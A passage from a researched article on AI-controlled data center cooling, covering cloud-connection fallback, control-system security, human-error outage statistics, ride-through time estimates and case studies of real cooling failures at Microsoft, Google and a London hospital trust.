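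Alarms also need an independent route. During Microsoft's outage in November 2026, an email warning system failed and chlorine gas poisoned 15 hotel guests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft 365 outage leads to chlorine gas poisoning of 15 hotel guests*. If a BMS reports a lost AI connection only by email, an email outage could leave its operators unaware of the loss.

We found no public account of a data center overheating because its cooling AI lost its cloud connection. Fallback may be working, but operators also have little reason to publish such failures. Cloud outages are common enough to plan for. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. A cooling failure at a cloud provider could therefore cut off the AI that controls cooling at another company's data center.

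### Securing the remote connection

A connection that lets an AI change setpoints from outside the building may let an attacker do the same. In October 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Week of outages, plus real attacks on refrigeration controllers* (2026). The attack also affected three French blood banks, which had an offline fallback.

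The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has long advised operators to keep control systems off the public internet, separate them from business networks and secure any remote access they need. Many building owners don't follow this advice. Automated Logic's *The Controls Mandate* (2026) cites a study of more than 467,000 building management systems in which three out of four organizations had facilities vulnerable to attack, often because of insecure internet connections. Automated Logic sells building controls and benefits from the concern, but the supermarket attack shows the threat is real.

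A cooling AI needs much less access than a remote engineer does. NVIDIA's guide lets each outside program write only to its own section of the messaging system and advises keeping many operator controls off that system. An attacker who took over the AI could then request bad setpoints, but the BMS would still reject any outside its limits.

These limits don't help if the attacker gets into the BMS and changes them. Local fallback would then hand control of the plant to the compromised BMS, so staff would have to disconnect it and run the chillers and pumps from each machine's own control panel.

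## How often does human error cause data center outages?

The Uptime Institute treats human error as a contributing factor in data center outages, and rarely as the root cause. News reports often call it the main cause, including ITdaily's *Human Errors Remain Main Cause of Data Center Power Outages*, which cites Uptime. If operators' mistakes did cause most outages, giving the controls to software should make data centers more reliable as well as more efficient.

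### Power causes the most outages

Uptime's annual survey asks operators for the primary cause of their most recent impactful outage. Uptime Institute (2025) found that 45% named power and 14% named cooling. In 2026, Donnellan and colleagues found that 56% named power and 13% named cooling. Neither year's results list human error as a cause.

The rise in power's share may mean very little. Only 96 people answered the question in 2025 and 85 in 2026, and with random samples that small, chance alone could produce a difference of about 14 points. Power's share was 54% in 2024, so 2025 may have been an unusual year. Cooling's 13% represents about 11 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 22%.

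The ranking also depends on what counts as an outage. Uptime runs a separate resiliency survey that covers every interruption to an IT service, including those that start in an outside network or a cloud provider. In that survey, 23% of respondents named networks as their most common cause of interruptions, 21% named power and 8% named cooling (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, *Annual outage analysis 2026*, 2026).

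Human error can contribute to outages in any of these categories. Suppose a technician tests a backup generator and forgets to return its switch to automatic. A week later the grid fails, the generator doesn't start, and the servers go down when the batteries run out. Most operators would call this a power outage. Similarly, the outage analysis lists "cooling failure" as the cause of an 11-hour outage at the exchange operator CME, although it began with a procedural error during maintenance.

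The resiliency survey therefore has a separate question about human error. In February and March 2026, 220 operators rated how much human error had contributed to any significant, serious or severe outages at their organizations over the previous three years. Of these, 92% called it at least a minor contributor. Their answers were split almost evenly among minor, moderate and major, so about three in ten of all respondents called it major.

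### Where the 70% figure comes from

The estimate that human error causes about 70% of data center failures has circulated for years, and Uptime Institute once gave it as its usual figure. CNet Training describes a white paper from the equipment maker APC-Schneider Electric that attributes 70% of outages directly to human error, based on Uptime's database of abnormal incidents. Companies report these incidents in confidence, and most never led to an outage, so human error's share of the incidents could be quite different from its share of outages.

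Uptime Institute's later estimates use looser wording. One of them, based on records going back 25 years, was that roughly two in three outages involved human error in "some role". Its 2026 outage analysis estimates that two-thirds to four-fifths of major outages involve some element of human error.

The share of outages attributed to human error depends on whose errors count. Uptime Institute's *Outages* (2022) gives the example of a machine that fails because of a factory software error, where the mistake was a programmer's and not the data center staff's. CNet Training's *Human Error is Still the Main Cause of Data Center Failures* (2018) quotes a broader view from Uptime, which attributed all major failures in "normal peacetime" to human error and included managers and suppliers among the people responsible. That definition puts the share of major failures at 100%, which doesn't help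 in deciding whether to automate a technician's job.

Other organizations do count human error as a cause. Parametrix's *"Critical" cloud service outages up by nearly one fifth in 2024* attributes 68% of that year's cloud service interruptions to it. Parametrix monitors large cloud providers and sells insurance against such interruptions. Its figure is close to Uptime's old 70%, but the two cover different kinds of failure and use different definitions.

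### Weaknesses in the survey data

Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2025* (2025) advises readers to treat outage data skeptically. In the 2026 edition, Donnellan and colleagues rate the accuracy of Uptime's surveys as "fair/good" and that of public outage reports as "poor".

The surveys count respondents rather than outages, so an operator with one outage in three years and an operator with ten each give a single answer. The outage analysis nevertheless says that human error contributes to nine out of ten outages. It also describes the 92% as referring to each respondent's most recent impactful outage, although the question covered three years. A respondent with several outages could have answered "minor contributor" because of a mistake in just one.

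The answers are also self-reported, often by people with a stake in the explanation. Respondents to the annual survey include senior executives, IT managers and facilities managers as well as operations staff. A manager may blame a technician for ignoring a procedure that the technician considered impossible to follow. Uptime acknowledges that answers may vary by role, but its published results don't separate managers' answers from technicians'.

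Trends are hard to follow because the questions have changed. In 2022, Uptime found that nearly 40% of organizations had suffered a major outage caused by human error in the previous three years, according to Digitalisation World's *Downtime costs and consequences are worsening*. The later 92% figure does not show that the problem has more than doubled, because it includes organizations that considered human error a minor contributor, while the 2022 figure covers those that blamed an outage on it.

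### Is "human error" the right label?

Respondents to the resiliency survey can also choose up to three ways that human error contributed to outages. The 2025 figures here come from a Network World article that GIXtools reposted, and the 2026 figures come from 199 respondents.

| How human error contributed | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff failed to follow procedures | 58% | 59% |
| Processes or procedures were incorrect | 45% | 36% |
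| Installation issues | 24% | 25% |
| Problems with equipment in service | 19% | 25% |
| Too few staff | 18% | 23% |
| Frequency of preventive maintenance | 16% | 16% |
| Design issues or omissions | 14% | 16% |

Several of these answers concern decisions that technicians don't usually make, such as how many people work a shift, how often a pump gets maintenance or how the building is designed.

Even the top answer may hide other causes. In the generator example, an investigator could stop at the technician who forgot the switch. A more thorough investigation might find that the checklist didn't include the switch, that no alarm warned that the generator was out of automatic mode, and that the technician was working alone at the end of a 12-hour shift. ITPro's *Data center staff are getting burnt out* suggests that long shifts may explain some of the outages that operators attribute to human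 error.

Safety researchers have made this argument for decades. Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents, held that failures in complex systems need several contributing causes, "each necessary but only jointly sufficient". On this view, picking one cause as the root is always partly arbitrary. *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a post on the web operations blog Kitchen Soap, gives two reasons why investigators do it anyway. The engineers involved feel uncomfortable and want the investigation to end, and hindsight makes a complicated failure look simple and easy to foresee. On similar grounds, the Internet Society criticized a news headline that blamed human error for the 2022 outage at the Canadian telecom company Rogers.

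Heslin (2018) argues in *Solving the Issue of Complex Systems Failure* that data center companies wrongly blame front-line operators for management's mistakes. Managers make operator errors more likely when they cut maintenance budgets or leave too few trained people on site. Blaming the operator leaves those conditions in place.

One counterargument is that failures to follow procedures are still preventable, whatever their cause. Chris Brown, Uptime's chief technical officer, called them "100% under our control", unlike a manufacturing flaw in a battery unit. His colleague Andy Lawrence said that better training and procedures were probably the cheapest way to reduce outages. In the 2026 annual survey, 89% of respondents who had experienced an impactful outage said that better management, processes or configuration could have avoided it.

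These positions are partly compatible. If every contributing cause was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented that outage, so either a final check on the generator checklist or an alarm would have worked. The remaining disagreement is over who has to change. The survey evidence mostly supports Heslin, because management, processes and configuration are largely the company's responsibility. Brown himself said that operators struggle to write good processes and train people because the industry is expanding so fast and new staff have little experience.

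The 89% probably overstates how much operators could prevent in practice, since respondents already knew what had gone wrong. Adding a procedure after every outage also has drawbacks. Heslin cites a warning from Chris Clearfield and András Tilcsik's book *Meltdown* that experts tend to keep adding rules, which complicates simple tasks. Uptime also sells training and reviews of operating practices, so it has a commercial interest in recommending them.

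### What automation would change

The share of operators who expect AI to reduce human error fell from 51% to 40% in Uptime's surveys. More than 600 operators answered the question each year, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. Donnellan and colleagues suspect that operators are reacting to repeated reports of AI errors in other businesses. Operators haven't turned against AI in general, since the share expecting it to make staff more productive rose slightly, from 48% to 51%.

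Jacquie Davis, a research analyst at Uptime, interpreted the results as a sign that many operators are "nowhere near the point" of handing many control tasks to AI (Dubie, 2026, *Most corporate IT is off premises. Data center costs, staffing remain difficult*). That is plausible, but the drop doesn't show it. The same survey included a direct question about control, and the share willing to let AI choose setpoints barely changed.

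An AI cooling controller prevents some human errors, such as mistyping a setpoint, forgetting an adjustment on a busy shift or running the plant differently when another team is on duty. But much of the work in which operators report human error is installing, maintaining and switching equipment, which a cooling controller doesn't do. It wouldn't have returned the generator's switch to automatic, for example. Even a controller that prevented every outage whose primary cause was cooling would have prevented only about one in eight of the outages in the 2026 survey.

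Automation also moves some errors into configuration. Suppose an engineer means to set the AI's upper limit for chilled water at 56°F (13°C) but enters 65°F (18°C). If an operator entered 65°F as a setpoint, the water would start to warm at once, and someone would probably notice. As a limit, the wrong number might have no effect for weeks, until the weather changed and the AI calculated that warmer water would be more efficient. The BMS would block the higher setpoint only if someone had separately entered the correct limit there.

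Such errors can spread widely in cloud computing. Parametrix's *Critical Cloud Outage Events Down in 2025, But Outage Risk Remains Significant* (2026) traces major outages at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, all highly automated companies, to a faulty policy update, a failure in automated address management and a configuration change. Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026) notes that operators are investing more in automation and controls, but adds that more automation can cause "different classes of problems".

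In the 2026 resiliency survey, 53% of respondents who'd had major outages from IT systems or software cited software and firmware faults, and 51% cited configuration and change management, down from 62% the year before. Donnellan and colleagues see a shift from operator errors toward faults in the software itself. The evidence for this is weak because the 2026 figures come from only 74 respondents. A software fault may also result from a programmer's mistake.

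Automation can also make maintenance errors harder to spot. Heslin describes how the sociologist Charles Perrow traced the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident to a combination of small failures, including a plumbing problem, a stuck valve and an ambiguous indicator light. Perrow concluded that automation can help people manage such a plant but can also hide what is happening in it, because operators have to trust indicators instead of looking at the equipment. In a data center, an AI controller could speed up the pumps to compensate for a valve that a technician left half closed after a repair. Without an obvious rise in temperature, the mistake might stay hidden until a pump failed.

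The biggest gap in the statistics is the failures that people prevent. Cook (1998) writes in *How Complex Systems Fail* that a system's built-in safety components block most failures early, and that practitioners usually block those that get past them. When a technician on a round hears a worn bearing in a pump and starts the spare, there is no outage for a survey to record.

Suppose that in one year, staff at a group of data centers cause 10 outages by mistake and catch 50 equipment faults that would each have caused another. Removing the staff would prevent the 10 outages but allow up to 50 new ones, unless automation could catch the same faults. This would not be clear from the outage records, which would show the 10 outages caused by human error but not the 50 that staff prevented.

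Nobody knows the real ratio. To find out whether AI control makes cooling more reliable, researchers would need to compare similar sites with and without it, counting both outages and near misses. Uptime has many near misses in its confidential database but leaves them out of its outage analysis.

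## How long do people have when cooling stops?

Staff can prevent an outage only if they act before the servers overheat. In *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, Davis and Bizo (2023) define this window, the ride-through time, as the worst-case interval between a loss of cooling capacity and the resulting interruption to computing. At some sites a technician has time to walk to the plant and start a chiller by hand, while at others the servers slow down or shut off before anyone has read the alarm.

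### The calculation

A simple formula gives a first estimate:

rate of temperature rise = heat load ÷ heat capacity

Heat capacity is the energy it takes to warm something by one degree. Warming a kilogram by 1°C (1.8°F) takes about 4.2 kilojoules for water, 1 for air and 0.5 for steel. A kilowatt is one kilojoule per second, so dividing the heating power in kilowatts by the heat capacity in kilojoules per degree gives the warming rate in degrees per second.

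If some of the cooling still works, the rate of warming depends on how much heat it fails to remove. A site with 1,000 kilowatts of heat and 800 kilowatts of working cooling warms at one-fifth the speed it would with no cooling. A site that loses one of its five chillers therefore warms much more slowly than one that loses all its pumps, even if it has no spare chiller.

### An air-cooled room

Suppose a room has 1,500 cubic meters of air and servers that give off 1,000 kilowatts of heat. The air weighs about 1,800 kilograms, and warming it by 1°C takes about 1,800 kilojoules. If the air absorbed all the heat, it would warm by about 1,000 ÷ 1,800 = 0.56°C (1°F) a second.

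The usual temperature limits come from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. Engineered Systems' *The Heat Is On but the CRACs Are Off* cites ASHRAE's 2011 guidelines, which recommend server intake air of 18°C to 27°C (64°F to 81°F) and allow up to 32°C (90°F). Starting at 25°C (77°F), the room would pass 32°C in 13 seconds.

Real rooms take longer to heat up because metal, walls and floors absorb heat too. If this room holds 100 racks of 545 kilograms each, their metal has about 15 times the heat capacity of the air. If all the metal warmed along with the air, the temperature would rise by about 2°C (4°F) a minute and reach the limit in about three and a half minutes. The metal warms more slowly than the air, so the true time is between the two estimates. Fans bring it closer to the longer estimate by carrying heat to surfaces that are still cool.

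Most published simulations model power failures. Batteries in the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keep the servers running and producing heat, but the cooling equipment often has no power until generators start. *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, by Lin, Zhang and VanGilder, simulates this for a 400-kilowatt room with 4-kilowatt racks. The fans and pumps restarted on generator power after one minute, but the chiller took 12 minutes. The air warmed quickly at first, cooled when the pumps brought in cold water left in the pipes, and then climbed to 41°C (106°F). It stayed too hot until about 17 minutes after the failure.

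For that room, the formula gives a temperature rise of about 7°C (12°F) a minute if only the air absorbs heat. This fits Lin and colleagues' warning that the initial rise could easily be 5°C (9°F) a minute or more.

The simulation by Engineered Systems looks more alarming. With racks of about 4.5 kilowatts and no airflow, the air entering the servers went from 25°C to over 38°C (100°F) within 30 seconds. With 1.5-kilowatt racks, it stayed within the allowable range. The difference between the two studies is probably due to servers drawing in their own exhaust. Lin and colleagues' main model tracks the average air temperature, while this one tracks the air at the server intakes, in a room with nothing separating the hot and cold aisles. Air warms by 11°C (20°F) each time it passes through a server, so recirculated exhaust makes the intake air much hotter almost immediately.

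Barriers between the hot and cold aisles have mixed effects on how quickly servers' intake air heats up when cooling stops. Upsite's *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures* lists some kinds of barrier among the measures that slow the temperature rise more than colder supply air does. Lin and colleagues warn that if the coolers inside the barriers lose power, hot air leaks back to the servers and quickly raises their intake temperature.

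### A liquid-cooled rack

Liquid-cooled racks produce far more heat and have little material to absorb it. A 130-kilowatt rack is typical of current AI hardware. NVIDIA (2025) gives about 120 kilowatts for its GB200 rack, and Lenovo lists 118 kilowatts of liquid cooling and 18 kilowatts of air cooling for a GB300 rack.

If the coolant pumps keep running but the building's water stops carrying heat away, the rack's 130 kilowatts of heat stays in its coolant loop. A loop holding 100 liters has a heat capacity of about 420 kilojoules per degree Celsius, so the coolant warms by 130 ÷ 420 = 0.31°C (0.6°F) a second.

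NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* says the company's newest servers, called Rubin, can take coolant at up to 45°C (113°F). If the coolant normally enters at 35°C (95°F), it reaches that limit about 32 seconds after cooling stops. If the operator already runs it at 45°C to save energy, there is no margin.

The metal in the rack adds little time. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses a heat capacity of 12 kilojoules per degree for an eight-processor server, including the water inside it. Nine such servers would extend the 32 seconds to about 40.

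The air-cooled parts are a separate risk. If the air handlers fail while the liquid system keeps working, each GB300 rack in a full hall still releases 18 kilowatts of heat into the air, four times as much as each of the racks that overheated within 30 seconds in Engineered Systems' simulation.

### When the coolant stops moving

If the pumps stop, most of those 100 liters no longer help, because the coolant in the pipes can't reach the chips. Each chip's heat then goes into the chip itself, its cold plate and the small amount of liquid trapped there.

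In *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia shut off both pumps on a rack of 14 liquid-cooled servers. They timed how long the hottest-running server model took to start throttling, which is when a processor slows itself down to avoid overheating.

| Server load | Coolant at 45°C (113°F) | Coolant at 20°C (68°F) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 seconds | 34 seconds |
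| 25% | 56 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Idle | 305 seconds | 353 seconds |

The idle figures are uncertain because the paper also reports that idle servers never throttled. In the other results, load mattered more than coolant temperature. Making the coolant 25°C (45°F) colder gained only 11 seconds at full load.

These were 2017 servers with processors rated at up to 160 watts. The one they examined closely drew about 140 watts at full load. A 1,000-watt chip with the same heat capacity and temperature margin would throttle in three or four seconds, or somewhat longer with heavier cold plates. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* warns that a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second. Vertiv sells backup power equipment, but its figure isn't far from the estimate scaled from the 2017 servers.

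Good measurements on current chips are scarce. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a request for research proposals due in December 2025, says there were no published data on how fast liquid temperatures can safely rise. It requests tests on chips of up to 1,000 watts. It also says liquid-cooled servers throttle after about 30 seconds, compared with "time constants" of 5 to 10 minutes for air-cooled servers. A time constant measures how quickly a server's temperature responds to a change, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that liquid-cooled servers leave people much less time.

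Some liquid cooling systems allow more time. Davis and Bizo note that tanks that hold whole servers submerged in liquid can have longer ride-through times, because they contain more liquid. Some cold plates use a fluid that boils on the chip, and the boiling can keep removing heat for a while after a failure.

A partial cooling failure can be harmless. When Alkharabsheh and colleagues stopped one of the two pumps, the flow fell by about a third, but the chip warmed by less than 1°C. Their system was built for 42 servers and had only 14, so it had more flow than it needed. They expected the chips in a full rack to get warmer but still not throttle.

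### Stored cold water

A tank of chilled water can extend the time available from seconds to minutes if the pumps and fans keep running. Suppose a site stores 20 cubic meters (20,000 kg) of water, which can warm by 8°C (14°F) before it is too warm to cool the room. The tank can absorb 20,000 × 4.2 × 8 = 672,000 kilojoules. At a heat load of 1,000 kilowatts, that lasts about 11 minutes.

Lin and colleagues calculated the storage needed to keep a room at or below 32°C while a chiller restarts:

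| Computing load | 12-minute restart | 5-minute restart |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | None | None |
| 400 kW | 4.9 m³ | 1.3 m³ |
| 800 kW | 14.4 m³ | 4.9 m³ |
| 1,200 kW | 26.5 m³ | 9.5 m³ |

For 1,200 kilowatts and 12 minutes, the simple formula gives about 26 cubic meters of storage, almost the same as the simulation. Its estimate of nearly 9 cubic meters for 400 kilowatts is too high because, at low loads, the room and the water already in the pipes absorb much of the heat. In the simulation, tripling the load requires more than five times the storage because the room and pipes stay the same size.

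Efficiency measures can reduce this reserve. If an AI controller keeps the chilled water at 60°F (16°C) instead of 55°F (13°C), and the tank fills at that temperature, the usable rise falls from 8°C to about 5°C and the tank lasts about 7 minutes instead of 11. The upper limit an operator sets for the AI's water temperature therefore affects how much time staff will have when cooling stops.

### Restarting a chiller

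A chiller that loses power can't go straight back to full cooling. Its controller may have to reboot, and it checks the compressor, oil and water systems before starting. Manufacturers now compete on how quickly their machines recover:

| Chiller | Time after power returns |
|---|---|
| Typical chiller in 2013 | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Fast-restart chiller in 2013 | 4 to 5 minutes |
| Trane air-cooled, fast restart | Over 80% of earlier output in 2 min 40 s, full load in about 4 min 10 s |
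| Same model without fast restart | 80% in 15 minutes |
| Trane water-cooled centrifugal | Restart in as little as 43 seconds, 80% load in under 4 minutes |
| York YVAM | Earlier output in as little as 3 minutes |

The 2013 figures are from Lin and colleagues, and the others are from brochures by Trane (2024), Trane (2022) and Johnson Controls' *Quick Start for YORK YVAM* (2021). The brochure figures are likely to be favorable. Trane's 2024 promise of full operation in two minutes or less is contradicted by the sequence of events in the same brochure. In that sequence and in York's design, a UPS also keeps the chiller's controller on during the outage, so the controller doesn't need to reboot.

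Even a working chiller doesn't cool the room immediately, because the pipes are full of warm water. In Engineered Systems' timeline, all the chillers are at full output seven and a half minutes after the power fails, and cold water reaches the air handlers a minute later. Lin and colleagues point out that the plant also needs a cooling capacity greater than the servers' heat load to bring the room back to its original temperature.

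Trane's *Data Centers Rapid Restart* says a chiller that was running when the power failed will normally restart by itself. But if a chiller stopped because of a fault, someone may have to find the cause before the chiller is safe to run.

### What people can do in time

No operator seems to have published measured times for the steps before a manual restart, so the first three rows here are assumptions:

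| Step | Quick response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm and confirm it is real | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Find out what failed | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Walk to the plant | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Restart a chiller | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Total | 8 minutes | 35 minutes |

The quick response fits within the 11 minutes the tank provides, with little room for a mistake, but the slow one takes longer. Without a tank, both are too slow for the 1-megawatt room.

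| Failure | Time before the limit | What has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant stops in a liquid-cooled rack | Seconds, or about 30 with older chips | Spare pump, throttling, power cutoff |
| Coolant flows but loses no heat | 30 to 40 seconds with a 10°C margin | Automatic backup cooling or load reduction |
| 1 MW air-cooled room loses all cooling | 13 seconds to 3.5 minutes | Fans and pumps on UPS, automatic restart |
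| Same load with 20 m³ of cold water | About 11 minutes | Automatic restart, or staff who are already close by |
| Same tank, with 80% of cooling still working | About 56 minutes | Staff |

Backup power for pumps and fans is the first priority, because stored water is useless if nothing moves it. In Lin and colleagues' simulation, putting the fans and chilled water pumps on a UPS eliminated the first temperature spike. Backup power matters even more in a liquid-cooled hall, where servers can throttle after 23 seconds and a generator may take a minute to start, so Alkharabsheh and colleagues recommend a UPS for the coolant pumps too. According to Vertiv, most liquid-cooled installations have no dedicated backup power for cooling.

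Reducing the computing load also gives people more time. Halving the heat doubles how long a tank lasts, and if some cooling still works, the gain can be much larger. At a site with 1,000 kilowatts of heat and 800 of cooling, moving 200 kilowatts of work elsewhere stops the temperature rise. When Alkharabsheh and colleagues took the load off an overheating server, its chip returned to a safe temperature without the pumps. However, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study for data centers in space, concludes that moving work is too slow to be a chip's main protection and that power must cut off automatically within a few seconds. Staff can still decide beforehand which jobs to stop first.

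A supervisory AI may also be too slow. Google's system and the one tested by Luo and colleagues choose settings every five minutes, and a liquid-cooled rack without heat removal would pass its temperature limit well before then. Fast responses should therefore be built into the pumps, chillers and servers so that they work without the AI or the building management system (BMS).

Staff have much more time if the controls fail but the machines keep running. If the AI and the BMS both stop while the chillers and pumps hold their last settings, heat still leaves the building. The temperature rises only when the load or the weather changes so much that those settings no longer provide enough cooling, which could take hours. Manual takeover is most realistic in this situation, if someone on site knows how to run the plant.

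## What did people do when cooling failed at real data centers?

In the best-documented cooling failures, staff restarted machines by hand, turned servers off to reduce the heat, or did both. They often had more than an hour before equipment began to fail, far longer than the worst-case estimates for a full room, but still could not keep every server running.

Microsoft and Google publish reviews of their cloud outages with times to the minute, but hospitals and companies that rent out data center space tend to issue short statements with little detail about what staff did. All times in this section are local.

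### Sydney, August 2023

At 6:41 p.m. on August 30, 2023, the voltage dipped at a Microsoft data center campus in Sydney after lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles (29 km) away. Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*, which quotes Microsoft's final review at length, reports that chillers shut down in several buildings. Some restarted by themselves, but 13 did not.

Two of the data halls depended on a group of seven chillers, five running and two on standby. All five running chillers stopped, and only one of the standby units worked, according to the preliminary review quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. The halls needed at least four chillers, so if the standby unit kept running, staff had to restart three of the five stopped chillers in time.

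The times come from Data Center Dynamics and Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023):

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:41 p.m. | The voltage dipped. |
| 6:43 p.m. | The five chillers failed to restart. |
| 8:30 p.m. | Monitoring software reported storage and database failures. |
| 9:15 p.m. | Staff had tried several times to restart the five chillers, without success. |
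| 9:34 p.m. | Staff began shutting down the remaining equipment in the two halls remotely. |
| 10:12 p.m. | The chillers were running again. |
| 11:30 p.m. | The halls were back to normal temperatures. |
| 1:10 a.m. | All the equipment had power again. |
| 8:40 a.m. | Most services had recovered. |

The technicians went up to the roof and reset the chillers one after another, moving from building to building. They reached the five that served these two halls last. By then the water in the pipes was so hot that the chillers' self-protection mechanism blocked a restart. Shutting down the servers let the water cool to a safe temperature, and the chillers were running 38 minutes after the shutdown began.

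The outage affected Bank of Queensland, the airline Jetstar and others, including companies with no direct connection to the building. Global-Roam, a software company that serves Australia's electricity market, recorded its systems failing two hours after the voltage dip in *Operational Incident beginning 20:40 on Wed 30 Aug 2023* (2023). The market's operator declared a major incident later that evening. Microsoft finished restoring the last services on September 3.

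In its preliminary review, Microsoft said the night team of three was too small to restart the chillers quickly on such a large campus. In its final review, the company instead blamed the order in which they worked, and said three people would have been enough if they had started with the chillers carrying the most heat.

A hypothetical example shows why the order matters. Suppose the water in three buildings will be too hot for a restart after 40, 90 and 150 minutes, and the team needs 30 minutes at each building. If the team works from the most urgent building to the least, it finishes after 30, 60 and 90 minutes, in time for all three. In the opposite order, it reaches the most urgent building after 60 minutes, which is 20 minutes too late.

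The two reviews are compatible, because three people were too few for the order they followed but might have been enough for a better one. The final review's claim is plausible, but the events of that night can't confirm it because the team followed a different order. Michael Hughes, who runs Microsoft's data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, added that the figure of three covered only the people who could reset chillers. Other operations staff were also on site.

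Microsoft rewrote its emergency operating procedure so that staff would restart the chillers with the highest load first. It also increased the night team from three people to seven until it had changed the chiller management system, which should have restarted the chillers automatically. Hughes considered the software change the real solution and thought staff should never have had to intervene.

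John Booth, a data center consultant, told Data Center Dynamics that there was a more basic design flaw, because the voltage dip should have brought in backup generators before the cooling failed. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute said he had been involved in a similar incident, in which the water also became too hot for the chillers to start. An operator therefore needs to know the highest water temperature at which its chillers will restart and the highest air temperature its servers can take.

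### The Netherlands, July 2026

A much shorter voltage dip caused a similar failure at a Dutch data center that an outside company runs for Google. Google Cloud (2026) gives the most useful public account of people taking over from failed cooling controls.

At 1:24 a.m. on July 16, 2026, the voltage dropped for three milliseconds and breakers cut off both of the building's power feeds. Backup power worked on one side and failed on the other. The chiller controller went offline and did not signal the chilled water pumps to restart. The chillers still had power, but they shut down because no water was flowing through them. A redundant cooling source was unavailable because of construction work that staff already knew about.

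The first high-temperature alert came eight minutes after the fault. Six groups of storage machines shut themselves down about an hour later. The hall reached 44°C (111°F) at 3:29 a.m. Around 4:00, engineers began turning off the remaining servers and network equipment, and by 4:55 they had shut down everything they could reach.

Staff restored the flow of water by switching the pumps from "auto" to "hand", which runs them without a command from the automatic controls. Cooling had fully recovered by 6:05, four hours and 41 minutes after the fault. The report doesn't give the time of the switch. Staff may have needed most of that time to find the cause, or they may have restarted the pumps early and waited for the hall to cool.

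The outage lasted almost 15 hours and affected 24 private clouds belonging to 20 customers, along with nine customers of another service and users of a storage product. Afterwards, the facility team put a portable UPS on the chiller controllers so another power dip would not disable them.

Google's other plans suggest what slowed the response. It intends to set earlier temperature alerts, shut down servers automatically when a hall heats up quickly, and change how it classifies incidents so that more people are available. The storage team also plans to write procedures and hold a monthly emergency drill with the data center team.

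In this case, staff needed to recognize that the chillers were working and that the signal the pumps depended on would never come. They didn't have to coordinate a whole plant by hand. A technician who had only ever watched the plant on a screen might not have known that the "hand" setting existed.

### Other power faults

Electrical faults can also stop cooling equipment that seems to have plenty of backup. Slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US research center, describe a fault in one UPS that shut down all the chillers and water pumps. Staff noticed the problem when the diesel generators started. Computing staff turned off machines to reduce the heat while facilities staff traced the fault to a blown inverter.

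The facilities team then switched the affected circuits to a bypass connected directly to the grid and restarted the chillers and pumps. This restored the cooling but left the computers exposed to the next grid disturbance. The laboratory's staff did not yet know why one fault had stopped everything.

In November 2025, a power sag took every cooling unit offline at one of Microsoft's data centers in the Netherlands. As the temperature rose, the servers' built-in protection shut them down, according to W.Media's *'Thermal Event' at Microsoft Azure data center causes an outage*. The shutdown prevented heat damage but interrupted service for customers, and the Dutch national rail operator reported delays.

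When a storm hit several Microsoft facilities in the western United States, cooling problems also disrupted the power supply. According to a status message preserved in Pingoru's *Azure incident*, some backup generators could not synchronize under the sudden load. Others started but then shut down to avoid overheating, because the power failure had also affected their cooling. Staff who rely on generators to restore cooling may therefore find that the generators have failed too.

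### London, July 2022

On July 19, 2022, the United Kingdom recorded a temperature above 40°C (104°F) for the first time, and cooling failed at data centers belonging to Google and Oracle. According to Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022), several redundant cooling systems failed at once in one of its buildings, and the extreme heat outside made the problem worse. The report doesn't explain the mechanical fault or describe what the cooling controls did.

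Engineers received an alert about two cooling systems at 2:33 p.m. and began assessing their options at 3:02. At 4:06 p.m., Google stopped 42% of its preemptible virtual machines in the London region. Customers rent these machines cheaply on the understanding that Google can stop them at any time, so they were an obvious first choice for reducing heat. Stopping them was not enough, and at 6:05 p.m. engineers decided to power down the building's servers.

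The cooling was working again at 10:13 p.m. Google had restored its cloud services by 12:28 p.m. the next day, but a small number of virtual machines needed another 17 hours of work.

Google's staff also made the outage worse. The London region consists of three zones, which are meant to fail independently. At the start of the incident, engineers meant to steer internal traffic away from the affected zone but accidentally steered it away from all three. Some storage services then could not reach any copy of certain customers' data, even though other zones held intact copies. Google corrected the mistake at 8:35 p.m., and access returned immediately.

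Afterwards, Google promised to audit its cooling equipment worldwide, repair the software that moves services between zones, and develop ways to reduce a hall's heat gradually instead of turning everything off.

Oracle's account is much shorter. Tech Newsday's *Google And Oracle Data Cloud Shut Down As U.K. Battles Heatwave* (2022) quotes the company as blaming "unseasonal temperatures" for a problem with part of its cooling equipment. Oracle powered down what it called non-critical hardware. No detailed review from Oracle has turned up, so its staff's response can't be compared with Google's.

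Two data centers serving Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals failed that same day, according to a hospital trust's review. Workers wanted to hose down an overheating air-conditioning unit but couldn't find a tap, openDemocracy reported. The failure caused more than 100 delays to patients' care, and one patient missed an organ transplant.

The trust's review concluded that the incident was probably preventable. Computer Weekly reports that people had raised concerns about the cooling setup at one of the two data centers in 2018, four years before the incident, and that the trust never fully acted on them.

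### Singapore, October 2023

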